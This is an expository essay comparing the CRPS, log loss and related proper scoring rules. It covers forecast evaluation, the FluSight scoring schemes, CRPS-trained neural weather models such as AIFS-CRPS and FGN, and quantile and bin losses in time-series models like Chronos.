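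The CRPS of any fixed forecast changes with the outcome $y$ at a rate of $2F(y) - 1$, which is zero at the forecast's median. So the median is always the outcome with the lowest CRPS, however little probability lies there. If each spike in the gauge forecast becomes a narrow normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reading of 0 scores about 0.08 better than a reading of +1.

### Du's charge against non-local scores

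Du bases an argument on this oddity. Two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape, but A's peaks are at −1 and +1 and B's are at 0 and 2. An outcome of 0 falls on one of B's peaks and in the gap between A's. With the narrow normal curves, B's density at 0 is about 134,000 times A's, so its log loss is lower by 11.8. Yet A's CRPS is better by 0.08. In Du's own version, A has the better CRPS even though its density at the outcome is exactly zero.

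Du calls a score "implausible" if, for any ratio, however large, one forecast can give the outcome that many times more density than another and still score worse. The energy scores (including the CRPS), the quadratic score and the spherical score are implausible. Log loss can't be, because a higher density at the outcome is the only way to get a lower log loss. Du believes that every non-local score is implausible but proves it only for the popular families.

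The CRPS is distance-sensitive in the sense that it rewards moving probability toward the outcome, provided that none of it passes the outcome or moves away. Going from A to B moves half of the probability from −1 to 0, nearer the outcome, and the other half from +1 to 2, further away. With bare spikes the two changes cancel exactly, and both forecasts score 0.5. Du points out that Staël von Holstein, who showed in 1970 that a ranked score of this kind is sensitive to distance, called his own definition of distance restrictive.

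The reversal has a different cause under the quadratic score. Suppose forecast A is normal with centre −3 and standard deviation 0.5, and forecast B is normal with centre 3 and standard deviation 1. The quadratic score for densities is $-2p(y) + \int p(x)^2\,dx$, where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on the outcome, and is 0.56 for the sharper A and 0.28 for B. An outcome of −4.25 is two and a half standard deviations from A's centre and more than seven from B's. A gave that outcome about twenty billion times more density, yet A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.28. The second term is larger for a sharper forecast, and the first term makes up for this only when the outcome lands near the forecast's peak.

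If A is the true distribution, though, the reversal occurs only for outcomes more than 1.86 standard deviations from its centre, which happen 6% of the time, and A scores clearly better on average. Du's reversals are consistent with propriety, which only guarantees that no other forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. They involve single outcomes, or outcomes that follow neither forecast.

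### Covering both peaks

The CRPS is strictly proper, so a forecast that leaves out a real peak has a worse expected score than the true distribution. Suppose the gauge reads −1 half of the time and +1 the other half. A forecast that puts all its probability on +1 leaves a gap of one half between the cumulative curves over a width of 2, for an excess CRPS of $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$. Putting it all on the midpoint, 0, also gives an excess of 0.5. Spreading the probability evenly from −1 to +1 reduces the excess to 0.167, and only the correct two-peaked forecast brings it to zero.

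Log loss and the CRPS can favour different forecasts when the model can't represent the true distribution. Du considers outcomes that always fall at or very near 0 and a two-peaked forecast with only its centre adjustable. Fitting by CRPS centres the forecast on 0, with one peak on each side and almost no density where the outcomes fall. Fitting by log loss puts one peak on the outcomes and leaves the other two units away. The two forecasts get similar CRPS scores because their average distance from the outcomes is almost the same.

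A local score does not generally prevent this problem. Suppose the mismatch is reversed, so that the outcomes are −1 or +1 and the model can only produce a single normal curve. Minimising either log loss or the CRPS then gives a curve centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for log loss and $1/\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 1.20, for the CRPS. Both curves peak at 0, a value that never occurs.

### The price of a rare peak

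Two equal peaks are hard to miss. Now let the truth put probability $1 - \varepsilon$ on a common value and $\varepsilon$ on a rare one at distance $d$, and let the forecast give the rare value probability $p$ and the common value the rest. The cumulative curves differ by $\varepsilon - p$ over a width of $d$, so

$$\text{excess CRPS} = (\varepsilon - p)^2\, d$$

For the Brier score, both probabilities are wrong by the same amount:

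$$\text{excess Brier} = 2(\varepsilon - p)^2$$

The excess log loss is the KL divergence:

$$\varepsilon \ln\frac{\varepsilon}{p} + (1 - \varepsilon)\ln\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{1 - p}$$

Dropping the rare value altogether, with $p = 0$, costs $\varepsilon^2 d$ in CRPS and $2\varepsilon^2$ in Brier score. The excess log loss has no limit as $p$ approaches zero. For a rare value with a true probability of 1%:

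| Forecast probability of the rare value | Excess CRPS | Excess Brier | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000025 $d$ | 0.00005 | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 | 0.000081 $d$ | 0.00016 | 0.014 |
| one in a million | 0.0001 $d$ | 0.0002 | 0.082 |
| one in a billion | 0.0001 $d$ | 0.0002 | 0.151 |
| zero | 0.0001 $d$ | 0.0002 | infinite |

The square arises because an honest forecaster gains so little by including the rare value. When that value occurs, a forecast that left it out has a CRPS of $d$, while the honest forecast has $0.99^2 d$, or about $0.98d$. Including the rare value therefore lowers the penalty by about 2% on one occasion in a hundred and raises it slightly on the other ninety-nine.

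The columns are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly, but we can ask which other mistake would incur the same penalty. If both peaks are normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 degree and their centres are 20 degrees apart, forecasting only the common peak incurs the same penalty as misplacing the centre of an ordinary one-peaked forecast by 0.02 degrees under the quadratic score, 0.08 degrees under the CRPS and 2 degrees under log loss. A forecaster who has limited data and wants to minimise the CRPS would therefore be sensible to focus on the centre. The same comparison will matter for language models, where the rare peak may be one of many correct answers.

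### The case for a local score

Dividing log loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. If a forecaster's average log loss is one bit lower than her rival's, she has given the outcomes twice as much probability, on geometric average. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true distribution. In *Rational Decisions*, a reprinted 1951 lecture, Good (1992) suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted its connection with information theory. Du credits Good with the logarithmic score.

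The argument also has a betting version, in which a gambler divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to her probabilities $p$, and a bookmaker pays odds that would be fair under his probabilities $r$. When $y$ happens, her wealth is multiplied by $p_y / r_y$, so its logarithm grows by the bookmaker's log loss minus her own. As Du notes, a bookmaker who picks his forecast for its good CRPS can expect to lose money to a gambler whose forecast has a lower log loss.

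The same ratio appears in Bayes' rule. Someone who gives even odds to forecasters A and B and then observes $y$ should multiply the odds on A by $p_A(y)/p_B(y)$. In the two-peaked example, an outcome of 0 makes the odds 134,000 to 1 in favour of B, while the CRPS on that outcome favours A. Log loss is the only score that always ranks forecasters in the same order as their likelihoods.

Bernardo came to the question through the design of experiments. In theory a scientist should choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but she seldom has a clear idea of how useful her results will be. If her task is only to report a probability distribution, and the reward for the report is proper and local, the utility of an experiment becomes the Shannon information she expects from it. The proof given earlier for the underlying theorem assumed a differentiable score. McCutcheon's *In Favor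 of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

The argument from rescaling is more technical. Wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, and a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other. If $y^* = \phi(y)$ is any smooth, increasing function of the original variable, the density at the outcome becomes $p(y)/\phi'(y)$. The log loss becomes

$$-\ln p(y) + \ln \phi'(y)$$

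and the added term is the same for every forecaster, so the differences between them stay as they were. The CRPS has no such property. Take two single-value forecasts, 7 and 12.5 metres per second, and an outcome of 10. By CRPS, which here is just the absolute error, 12.5 wins, with 2.5 against 3. Cube everything and the forecasts are 343 and 1,953 for an outcome of 1,000. Now 7 wins, with 657 against 953. Du finds the same reversal with a pair of two-peaked forecasts, for wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9.

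Waghmare and Ziegel point out that a change of units, such as from knots to kilometres per hour, doesn't affect CRPS rankings. A grid operator who loses money in proportion to the error in megawatts may well want the ranking to depend on the variable used. For her, invariance is a sign that the score doesn't account for her costs.

### The case against

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, wanted a way to compare competing probabilistic theories against experiments, and derived the quadratic score from four properties. One of them, a kind of neutrality, requires the loss from using $p$ when $q$ is true to equal the loss from using $q$ when $p$ is true. The Brier score has this property, but log loss does not. Forecasting one in a million when the truth is 1% adds 0.082 nats to the expected log loss, while forecasting 1% when the truth is one in a million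 adds 0.010.

Selten's more famous objection concerns very small probabilities. Log loss is very sensitive to small differences between them, and it makes describing an extremely improbable event as impossible "an unforgivable sin", in a phrase that Du quotes. A theory that fits 999 observations well but assigns zero probability to the thousandth has an infinite loss.

Du replies that the forecaster shouldn't have said zero. An insurer who believed a probability of zero would charge nothing for the cover. This seems right about zeros, but it doesn't answer the first half of the complaint. Changing a forecast from one in a million to one in a billion changes the log score by 6.9 on a single observation, about as much as a forecaster gains by doubling her probability on ten other observations. Hardly anyone can tell from data which of those two small probabilities was better.

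Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a score robust if, for any given forecast, the loss stays bounded however extreme the outcome. Neither log loss nor the CRPS is robust in this sense. For a normal forecast, the CRPS is less sensitive to extreme outcomes than log loss. For a Laplace forecast, which has heavier tails, both grow in proportion to the error, so the CRPS loses this advantage.

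In one of Bolin and Wallin's examples, a single outlier makes both log loss and the CRPS favour the model they consider clearly worse. Two models each forecast two quantities. The first quantity turns out to be 0, and both models centre on 0, the first with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second with 0.1. The second quantity turns out to be 0.5, and both models are badly wrong, with centres of 5 and 4.9. Bolin and Wallin prefer the first model, but the second model's forecast of the outlier is slightly wider and slightly closer, which gives it the lower average log loss (6.38 against 6.42) and the lower average CRPS (1.97 against 2.02).

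Their robust version of the CRPS replaces the distance $\lvert x - y \rvert$ with $\min(\lvert x - y \rvert, c)$, so any distance beyond $c$ counts as $c$. The score is still proper, but the penalty for dropping a distant rare peak falls from $\varepsilon^2 d$ to $\varepsilon^2 c$. A score that gives little weight to a broken sensor's reading will give equally little to a real but rare event at the same distance, since the two look identical in the data.

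On another point Bolin and Wallin side with log loss. When some outcomes are much more predictable than others, the CRPS gives most weight to the unpredictable ones. A 20% error in the standard deviation costs ten times as much if the true value is 1 as it does if the true value is 0.1, whereas log loss treats the two alike. Their remedy, the scaled CRPS, is (as a loss)

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lvert X - y\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\lvert X - X'\rvert} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \mathbb{E}\lvert X - X'\rvert$$

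In simulations of a series with changing volatility, they tested how often each score ranked the right model above one with the wrong noise level. The scaled CRPS and log loss did almost equally well, and the ordinary CRPS did considerably worse. So a score doesn't have to be local to share this virtue of log loss. The property isn't always a virtue, though. If the outcomes are cases of a disease by county, weighting every county equally gives each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one.

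The simplest argument against locality is that near misses are useful. A hospital that prepares for 500 patients and receives 510 is much better off than if it had prepared for 50, so a score should distinguish between those forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the CRPS as intuitive and interpretable for this reason, whereas Du denies that non-local scores have a direct meaning for decisions. Du also argues that users who know how much harm different misses cause should evaluate forecasts by that harm instead of using a scoring rule. If the concern is that imprecise instruments make the outcome uncertain, Du's answer is to blur the forecast with the instrument's error distribution and then take the log loss.

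Both answers are good when they apply. But Du concedes that users can rarely specify how bad each error would be for them, and when they can't, roughly accounting for distance may serve them better than ignoring it.

### Judging forecasts and fitting models

Much of this dispute is about evaluation. The arguments from bits, bets and Bayesian odds, and from reversals on single outcomes, concern how to compare two finished forecasts. Selten was comparing theories, and the hospital is choosing a forecaster. None of these arguments directly establishes which score an optimiser should minimise, and a model trained on one score can always be evaluated with another.

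Rescaling the outcome can also affect training if the model is misspecified. Under log loss, a fit to wind speed and the matching fit to wind power give the same model, but under CRPS they generally don't. Outliers can also change both rankings and fits.

The penalty for missing a rare peak matters mostly in training, because an optimiser can remove it by adding the peak. The sensitivity that Selten objected to is useful here because it strongly pushes the model to keep some probability on rare events. An evaluator who finds log loss too harsh could still want it for training. Du recommends only that every evaluation include log loss alongside whatever else it reports.

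### A limit on flu scores

US influenza forecasters have tried several compromises. In the FluSight contest run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams used to divide their probability among narrow bins, such as tenths of a percentage point in the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The agency used log loss but capped it at 10, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. It wrote the score as a reward, so the cap was a floor at −10.

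The cap makes the score slightly improper. A forecaster who declares an outcome of probability $\varepsilon$ impossible incurs a loss of 10 instead of $-\ln \varepsilon$ if it happens, and moving that probability elsewhere reduces the average loss by roughly $\varepsilon$. The net effect is a lower expected loss when $-\ln\varepsilon + 1 > 10$, or for outcomes rarer than about one in 8,100. In an evaluation, this small distortion is worth accepting because the cap keeps one surprise from ruining a season's average. It would be worse in training, because the loss is flat beyond the cap and a model that had already dropped an outcome would get no gradient to restore it.

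FluSight also gave credit for near misses by adding up the probability in the bins within half a percentage point of the outcome before taking the logarithm. This score is also improper. Suppose three neighbouring bins are equally likely and the score counts one bin on either side of the outcome. An honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.27, while a forecast that puts all its probability on the middle bin has a loss of zero.

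From the 2021–22 season, FluSight asked for quantiles of hospital admissions and scored them with the weighted interval score, which the Covid-19 Forecast Hub had already adopted. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain a share $1 - \alpha$ of the outcomes, the interval score is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the outcome to the interval})$$

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. A weighted average over many such intervals, together with the absolute error of the median, approximates the CRPS. The score is proper, needs no cap to stay finite and gives credit for near misses. It also inherits the CRPS's indifference to rare peaks, and the format adds to it: the outermost quantiles are 1% and 99%, so a severe season to which a team gives half a per cent barely moves any number it submits.

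## Global weather models trained on CRPS

FluSight teams and regression-corrected ensembles forecast one number at a time, while a global weather model forecasts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at up to a million grid points and at thirteen heights. The newest models are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A network predicts the atmosphere's state 6 or 12 hours ahead from its recent state, then runs again on its own output to forecast further ahead.

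### Squared error and the blurred map

The first of these networks produced a single map and minimised its squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is blurred because it averages several sharp weather maps.

Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 20 hectopascals at one of two equally likely places. A forecaster who picks one place is exactly right half the time. Otherwise she is wrong by 20 at both places, because she predicted a storm where none came and missed the one that did. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Her squared error summed over the two places is 800 in that case and 400 on average. A forecast of a 10-hectopascal dip at both places always has a squared error of 200, although that weather cannot occur. With ten equally likely places, a forecast of a 2-hectopascal dip at each minimizes the expected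 squared error, so predicted storms fade as the lead time grows and their possible positions multiply.

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in ECMWF's network, AIFS. The version trained on squared error produces visibly less fine detail in a ten-day wind forecast than in a one-day forecast. Running several such networks side by side only partly helps, because their forecasts tend to be too similar.

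### Log loss needs a density

A forecast that gives a probability distribution over maps does not need to average them, but training it with log loss requires computing the density it gives to the map that occurred. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying token probabilities, one step per token. The model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), outputs 87 million numbers per map, so the same method would take 87 million steps. A single normal distribution over the whole map would need nearly $4 \times 10^{15}$ covariances. Treating the numbers as independent would make log loss easy to compute, but maps drawn from such a forecast would look like static.

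It is much easier to build a network that turns random noise into maps. Such a network can produce samples but generally can't compute their density, and sometimes no density exists. FGN, the model of Alet and colleagues, starts from 32 random numbers, so for given starting weather its possible maps lie on a surface of at most 32 dimensions inside a space of 87 million. The observed map will practically never lie exactly on that surface, so the log loss would be infinite.

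There are two common ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a diffusion model, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learns to remove noise from maps and makes a forecast by starting from pure noise and denoising it over many passes through the network. The other is to train on the CRPS, which needs only samples.

### Learning from a few noisy runs

AIFS-CRPS, the ensemble version of AIFS, learns to make six-hour forecasts as follows:

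1. Take the state of the atmosphere at some past moment, and the state six hours before that, from ERA5.
2. Draw fresh Gaussian noise for each ensemble member and feed it into the layers that rescale the signals inside the network.
3. Run the network once per member, always with the same weights. This gives two or four different maps.
4. For each variable at each grid point, compute the CRPS of those few values against the value in ERA5, and take a weighted average.
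5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent through all of the runs.

If the network ignored the noise, all members would be identical and the CRPS would reduce to the absolute error. The network can lower its loss by using the noise to spread the members out wherever the outcome is uncertain. Later in training, it forecasts up to twelve steps in a row, covering 72 hours, before each weight update. After training, users can generate as many members as their computing resources allow.

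For members $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and an outcome $y$, the two-term formula gives the ordinary ensemble CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \lvert x_j - y\rvert - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \lvert x_j - x_k\rvert$$

The double sum, which rewards spread, includes $M$ pairs in which a member meets itself, at a distance of zero. These pairs dilute the reward for spread, and small ensembles suffer most. The fair CRPS leaves them out of the count:

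$$\text{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \lvert x_j - y\rvert - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} \lvert x_j - x_k\rvert$$

If the members are independent draws from a distribution, the average of this score is the CRPS of that distribution, however small the ensemble.

The fair version has a flaw, which is easiest to see with two members:

$$\text{fCRPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x_1 - y\rvert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x_2 - y\rvert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert$$

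If $x_1$ equals $y$, the first term is zero and the other two cancel, whatever $x_2$ is, so even a temperature of 500 degrees would add nothing to the loss. The terms also cancel whenever $y$ lies between the two members. Extreme members still raise the average loss over many cases, because two independent draws often land on the same side of the outcome. But when the terms cancel, there is no gradient to move an extreme member closer to the outcome. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) found in *FourCastNet 3* that the fair CRPS occasionally made early training unstable.

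Lang, Alexe and colleagues therefore mix the two versions into an almost fair CRPS:

$$\text{afCRPS} = \alpha\,\text{fCRPS} + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{CRPS}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

The table compares the three for an ensemble of two. The last column gives the forecast standard deviation that minimises the expected loss, as a fraction of the true standard deviation, assuming that forecast and truth are both normal with the same mean.

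| Version | Loss when one member is right and the other is 10 degrees off | Best spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 38% |
| Almost fair | 0.125 | 95% |
| Fair | 0 | 100% |

The almost fair CRPS slightly reduces the ensemble's spread but keeps a weak penalty on outlying members. Training with a larger ensemble also reduces the underestimation of spread. With 16 members, the spread that minimizes the ordinary CRPS is 89% of the true spread.

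The fair CRPS also depends on the members being independent. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) studies corrections that adjust each member using the ensemble mean. With two members, such a correction can push one up and the other down, without penalty, until the outcome nearly always falls between them. In the calculation for normal forecasts, the spread is too large at every finite ensemble size, and with two members there is no best width. AIFS-CRPS avoids this by running its members separately.

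### Results against physics and diffusion

Lang, Alexe and colleagues compared 50-member AIFS-CRPS forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS was better by 5% to 20% for most upper-air variables. This was true even of a version with grid points about 110 kilometres apart, although the physics-based model used a 9-kilometre grid. The 30-kilometre version of AIFS-CRPS took about four minutes on one graphics processor to produce one member's 15-day forecast.

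ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS did worse than the centre's physics-based ensemble at and above the 100-hectopascal level, where its loss gave errors little weight. Its rain forecasts were better for about eight days and worse after that. Individual members stayed sharp for the whole forecast, but this was not due to CRPS alone. In early versions, spurious small-scale ripples built up in smooth fields, and to suppress them the developers had to remove fine detail from the previous state before adding the network's predicted change. In July 2025, ECMWF put a CRPS-trained ensemble version of AIFS into operation alongside its physics-based ensemble.

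FGN trained on the fair CRPS with only two ensemble members. Its baseline was GenCast, which had already outperformed the physics-based ensemble. FGN had a lower CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its average tropical cyclone track was about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's was at two.

FGN is also bigger than GenCast, takes shorter time steps and combines four separately trained networks. Alet and colleagues removed these advantages in turn. A single network with GenCast's size and time step, and no training on its own output, still beat GenCast on more than 90% of targets, but its average lead was 2.7%. Training it on its own output raised the lead to 4%. So more than a third of the full model's lead came from its size, time step and use of four networks. The rest reflects the difference between CRPS training and diffusion as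 complete methods, because FGN adds noise to its network's layers while GenCast refines a noisy map.

Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 beat the physics-based ensemble and nearly matched GenCast, and it produced a 15-day forecast in about a minute, eight times as fast as GenCast. Nvidia trained it first on the ordinary CRPS, using 16 ensemble members to limit the loss of spread, and then on the fair CRPS with two and four members. Nvidia also redesigned the network around the geometry of the sphere and added a second term to the loss, so the good results can't be attributed to the CRPS alone.

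### Right at every point, wrong as a map

That second term is meant to address the main worry about these models, which is that the CRPS scores each location separately. Bonev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a perfect ensemble whose members are shuffled independently at every grid point. Each point keeps the same set of values, so its CRPS is unchanged, but every map becomes a patchwork of pieces from different forecasts.

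The average CRPS depends only on the marginal distributions, one per location and variable, and not on the joint distribution, which also describes how the values vary together. It is proper for whole maps, since no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but it is not strictly proper, since many wrong forecasts have the same expected score as the true one.

Suppose two neighbouring towns will both get 10 millimetres of rain or both stay dry, with equal probability. The table scores three forecasts that each give either town an even chance of rain:

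| Forecast | CRPS at each town | Energy score for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both wet or both dry | 2.5 | 3.54 |
| Each town independent | 2.5 | 4.27 |
| Exactly one town wet | 2.5 | 6.46 |

Someone watching a river fed by both towns needs the first forecast, and the CRPS cannot tell it from the third.

A forecast can also be too strongly correlated across locations. A network could use its noise to pick a single percentile and output that percentile everywhere, so that one member was unusually warm across the whole planet and another unusually cold. Every marginal distribution would be right, so the average CRPS would be as good as possible.

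Yet the global models mostly get joint patterns right. Alet and colleagues checked this by averaging each forecast over regions from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across before scoring it, because a regional average depends on how its parts vary together. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on this test, a larger margin than at single points, even though GenCast is a diffusion model trained on whole maps. Alet and colleagues suspect that this is due to FGN's 32 random numbers. Each number affects the whole globe through shared weights, so the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to get the links between them right too. FGN's forecasts sometimes show faint honeycomb patterns that follow its internal mesh, which they think may come from too few degrees of freedom in the noise.

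This can't be the full explanation, because AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise at every point of its internal grid and its maps also look realistic. Training on several steps may also help, since an incoherent map at hour 6 is a poor starting point for hour 12 and is therefore penalised indirectly. But the stripped-down FGN, which had no such training, generally beat GenCast on the regional averages. Nobody has shown which features of a network are enough to produce coherent maps.

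### Changing only the loss

The cleanest test for global models comes from ECMWF. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained the same one-degree network three times, each with a different loss: the almost fair CRPS, an energy score over the whole globe, and an energy score over each point and its neighbours. The neighbourhood score cannot detect long-range links, so they added a tenth of the global score to keep the loss strictly proper. Skill was broadly similar, with only small differences outside the tropics. In the tropics, the model trained with the neighbourhood score did somewhat better than the CRPS model, and the model trained with the global energy score did somewhat worse.

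The energy score is strictly proper for whole maps, but it brought no general gain. The average *squared* distance between two random maps is the sum of the average squared differences at each point, so it doesn't depend on how the points vary together. The energy score detects this dependence only because it takes the square root before averaging. That matters a great deal with two towns, but over a map with thousands of separate weather features, the distances hardly vary from one pair of maps to the next, so taking the root first changes little.

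Losses that treat large and small features separately had a clearer effect. In twelve further runs, every such loss made the mix of large and small features in the forecast maps more realistic, though the researchers think the largest differences came from how much weight each scale received. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), an earlier ECMWF test, found that such a loss controlled small-scale variability better without reducing skill. FourCastNet 3's extra term also separates features by size, breaking each map into waves of different lengths and applying the CRPS to the strength of each wave, which depends on every point on the map.

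In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, Choi and Hong (2026) run the forecast and the real weather through a frozen copy of their model and include the CRPS of its internal signals in the loss. Each signal combines several variables and neighbouring places. In a small version of the network, this lowered the ordinary CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time. Some of that gain may come from the frozen copy extending the loss further ahead, to 30 hours.

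The per-point CRPS fails most clearly on a different kind of task. In *STIPP*, Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026) built a network that turns a coarse forecast for the French Alps into hourly forecasts of temperature, humidity, wind and rain at 122 weather stations. They trained the same architecture, with 32 random numbers as in FGN, once with the CRPS of each hour and once with the energy score of each station's whole 42-hour series.

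| | Energy-score training | CRPS training |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, temperature | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CRPS, wind | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Energy score across stations, temperature | 10.70 | 10.80 |
| Energy score across stations, rain | 2.81 | 2.92 |

The choice of loss hardly affected these numbers, but the forecasts looked quite different. In an example from Zermatt, the CRPS-trained members were smooth curves stacked one above another, whereas real rain starts and stops. Landry and colleagues suggest that the network was producing something like quantiles, which is the overly orderly solution described above. Training on the energy score gave more varied members, though they still changed too little from hour to hour, especially for wind and rain.

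So a small noise vector doesn't guarantee realistic patterns. Landry and colleagues point out that the global models build a forecast step by step, whereas STIPP outputs all 42 hours at once. Its architecture therefore imposes less structure, and more of the structure has to come from the loss. They also wonder whether 32 random numbers were too few for weather this erratic.

### Comparisons that change the method too

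*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared CRPS training with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, on four simulated systems such as fluid flows and chemical reactions, using models of matched size and computing budget. The CRPS ensembles' prediction intervals typically contained the true value at closer to the stated rate. Compression explains much of this difference. The flow-matching models worked on compressed versions of the maps, as is common to reduce computation. Without compression, their coverage was comparable to that of the CRPS ensembles, but they ran much more slowly. The study measured coverage separately for each value on the map, so it did not test joint patterns, and shuffling each value independently among the ensemble members would leave the coverage unchanged.

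Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, found a different weakness in CRPS training. Networks trained to forecast three or five days ahead in a single step overfitted, with the training loss still falling as the loss on new data began to rise. The researchers addressed this with a technique adapted from diffusion models. During training, the network also sees the correct answer with a random amount of noise added, from almost none to enough to make it useless. When forecasting, it gets pure noise instead. With FGN's architecture, this reduced the CRPS three days ahead from 0.1868 to 0.1692, or 9%, but by less than 1% at twelve hours. The method still scores each value separately with CRPS and changes only the training tasks, so the gain shows that plain CRPS training had fallen short even on the marginals that it does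 score.

A model trained on joint patterns can also get them wrong. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, Howard and Barnes (2026) trained a diffusion model to forecast sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead. At every lead time, the model beat random draws from past years on CRPS but did worse than them on the variogram score, which compares the typical size of the differences between pairs of gauges in the forecast with the size observed. When Howard and Barnes shuffled the ensemble members separately at each gauge, the energy score barely changed, while the variogram score changed a great deal.

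In a toy atmosphere with 40 variables, the diffusion model's joint skill still lagged behind its marginal skill in five- and ten-day forecasts, even when the training data was increased to the equivalent of 170 years. An ensemble run with the true equations had a much smaller gap at five days. Both test systems are far smaller than a global model, and neither network was trained on the CRPS, so the results don't show how well AIFS-CRPS or FGN would do on the same test.

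## Numbers written as tokens

A weather network outputs temperatures directly as numbers, but a language model outputs probabilities for the entries in its vocabulary, so numbers have to be written as tokens before it can predict them. The usual training loss is then log loss, which treats 19 and 60 as equally wrong when the answer is 18.

### Chronos and its bins

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an ordinary language model, with almost no changes, can forecast time series such as sales or electricity demand. The model first divides each series by the average absolute value of its recent history, which puts a shop selling five units a day and one selling five thousand on a similar scale. It then cuts the range from −15 to +15 into 4,094 bins, each about 0.0073 wide, and treats each bin as a token. To forecast, it draws one token at a time, feeds it back in and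 converts the tokens to values. Repeating this gives many possible futures.

The team trained standard T5 language models, with 20 million to 710 million parameters, using log loss over these bins. They note that this loss is not distance-aware, because it takes no account of a bin being closer to its neighbour than to the bin after that. They expected the model to learn from the data which bins are close together.

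The model can learn which bins are close together through its output layer. Each bin has its own vector of weights, and the bin's logit is the product of this vector with the network's internal summary of the history. If similar histories sometimes lead to bin 2,000 and sometimes to bin 2,001, the gradient of log loss pulls both vectors toward the same summaries, so the vectors come to resemble each other. A history that raises the probability of one bin then tends to raise the other's too. This takes a lot of data. Chronos was trained on 200,000 batches of 256 series with 64 values to predict in each, or about 3.3 billion targets, an average of 800,000 per bin. With a thousand targets, most bins would never occur.

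In return, Ansari and colleagues could use existing language-model software unmodified and did not have to assume any shape for the forecast. Unlike a normal curve, a histogram over 4,094 bins can have two peaks, or a spike at zero for days without sales. They considered this flexibility especially valuable for a model that handles data from many fields, though they concede that treating the bins as ordered would arguably be more appropriate.

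Chronos is trained with a loss that ignores the distance between bins, yet on 27 datasets absent from its training data it forecast about as well as the best deep-learning models trained on each dataset separately. Log loss is strictly proper for bins, as it is for any other categories, so with enough data it leads to the correct histogram, in which neighbouring bins also have the correct probabilities.

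### Quantile loss

Amazon's next version, Chronos-Bolt, replaced log loss with quantile loss. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$. If the forecast for this quantile is $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y - q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At the 0.9 level, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast $q$, and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit when the outcome lies above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit when the outcome lies below. The two effects balance when 90% of outcomes lie below $q$. At the 0.5 level, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

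The CRPS is twice the average quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. A model trained on nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, therefore minimises a rough approximation of the CRPS. The flu forecasters' interval score also approximates the CRPS, but its outermost levels are 0.01 and 0.99, so the nine-level loss is even less sensitive to rare peaks.

Quantile loss has become popular. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen pretrained models with a disclosed forecasting loss. Quantile loss is the most common, used by six of them (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Kairos, YingLong and FlowState). Only the original Chronos uses log loss on bins, though three others apply log loss to densities.

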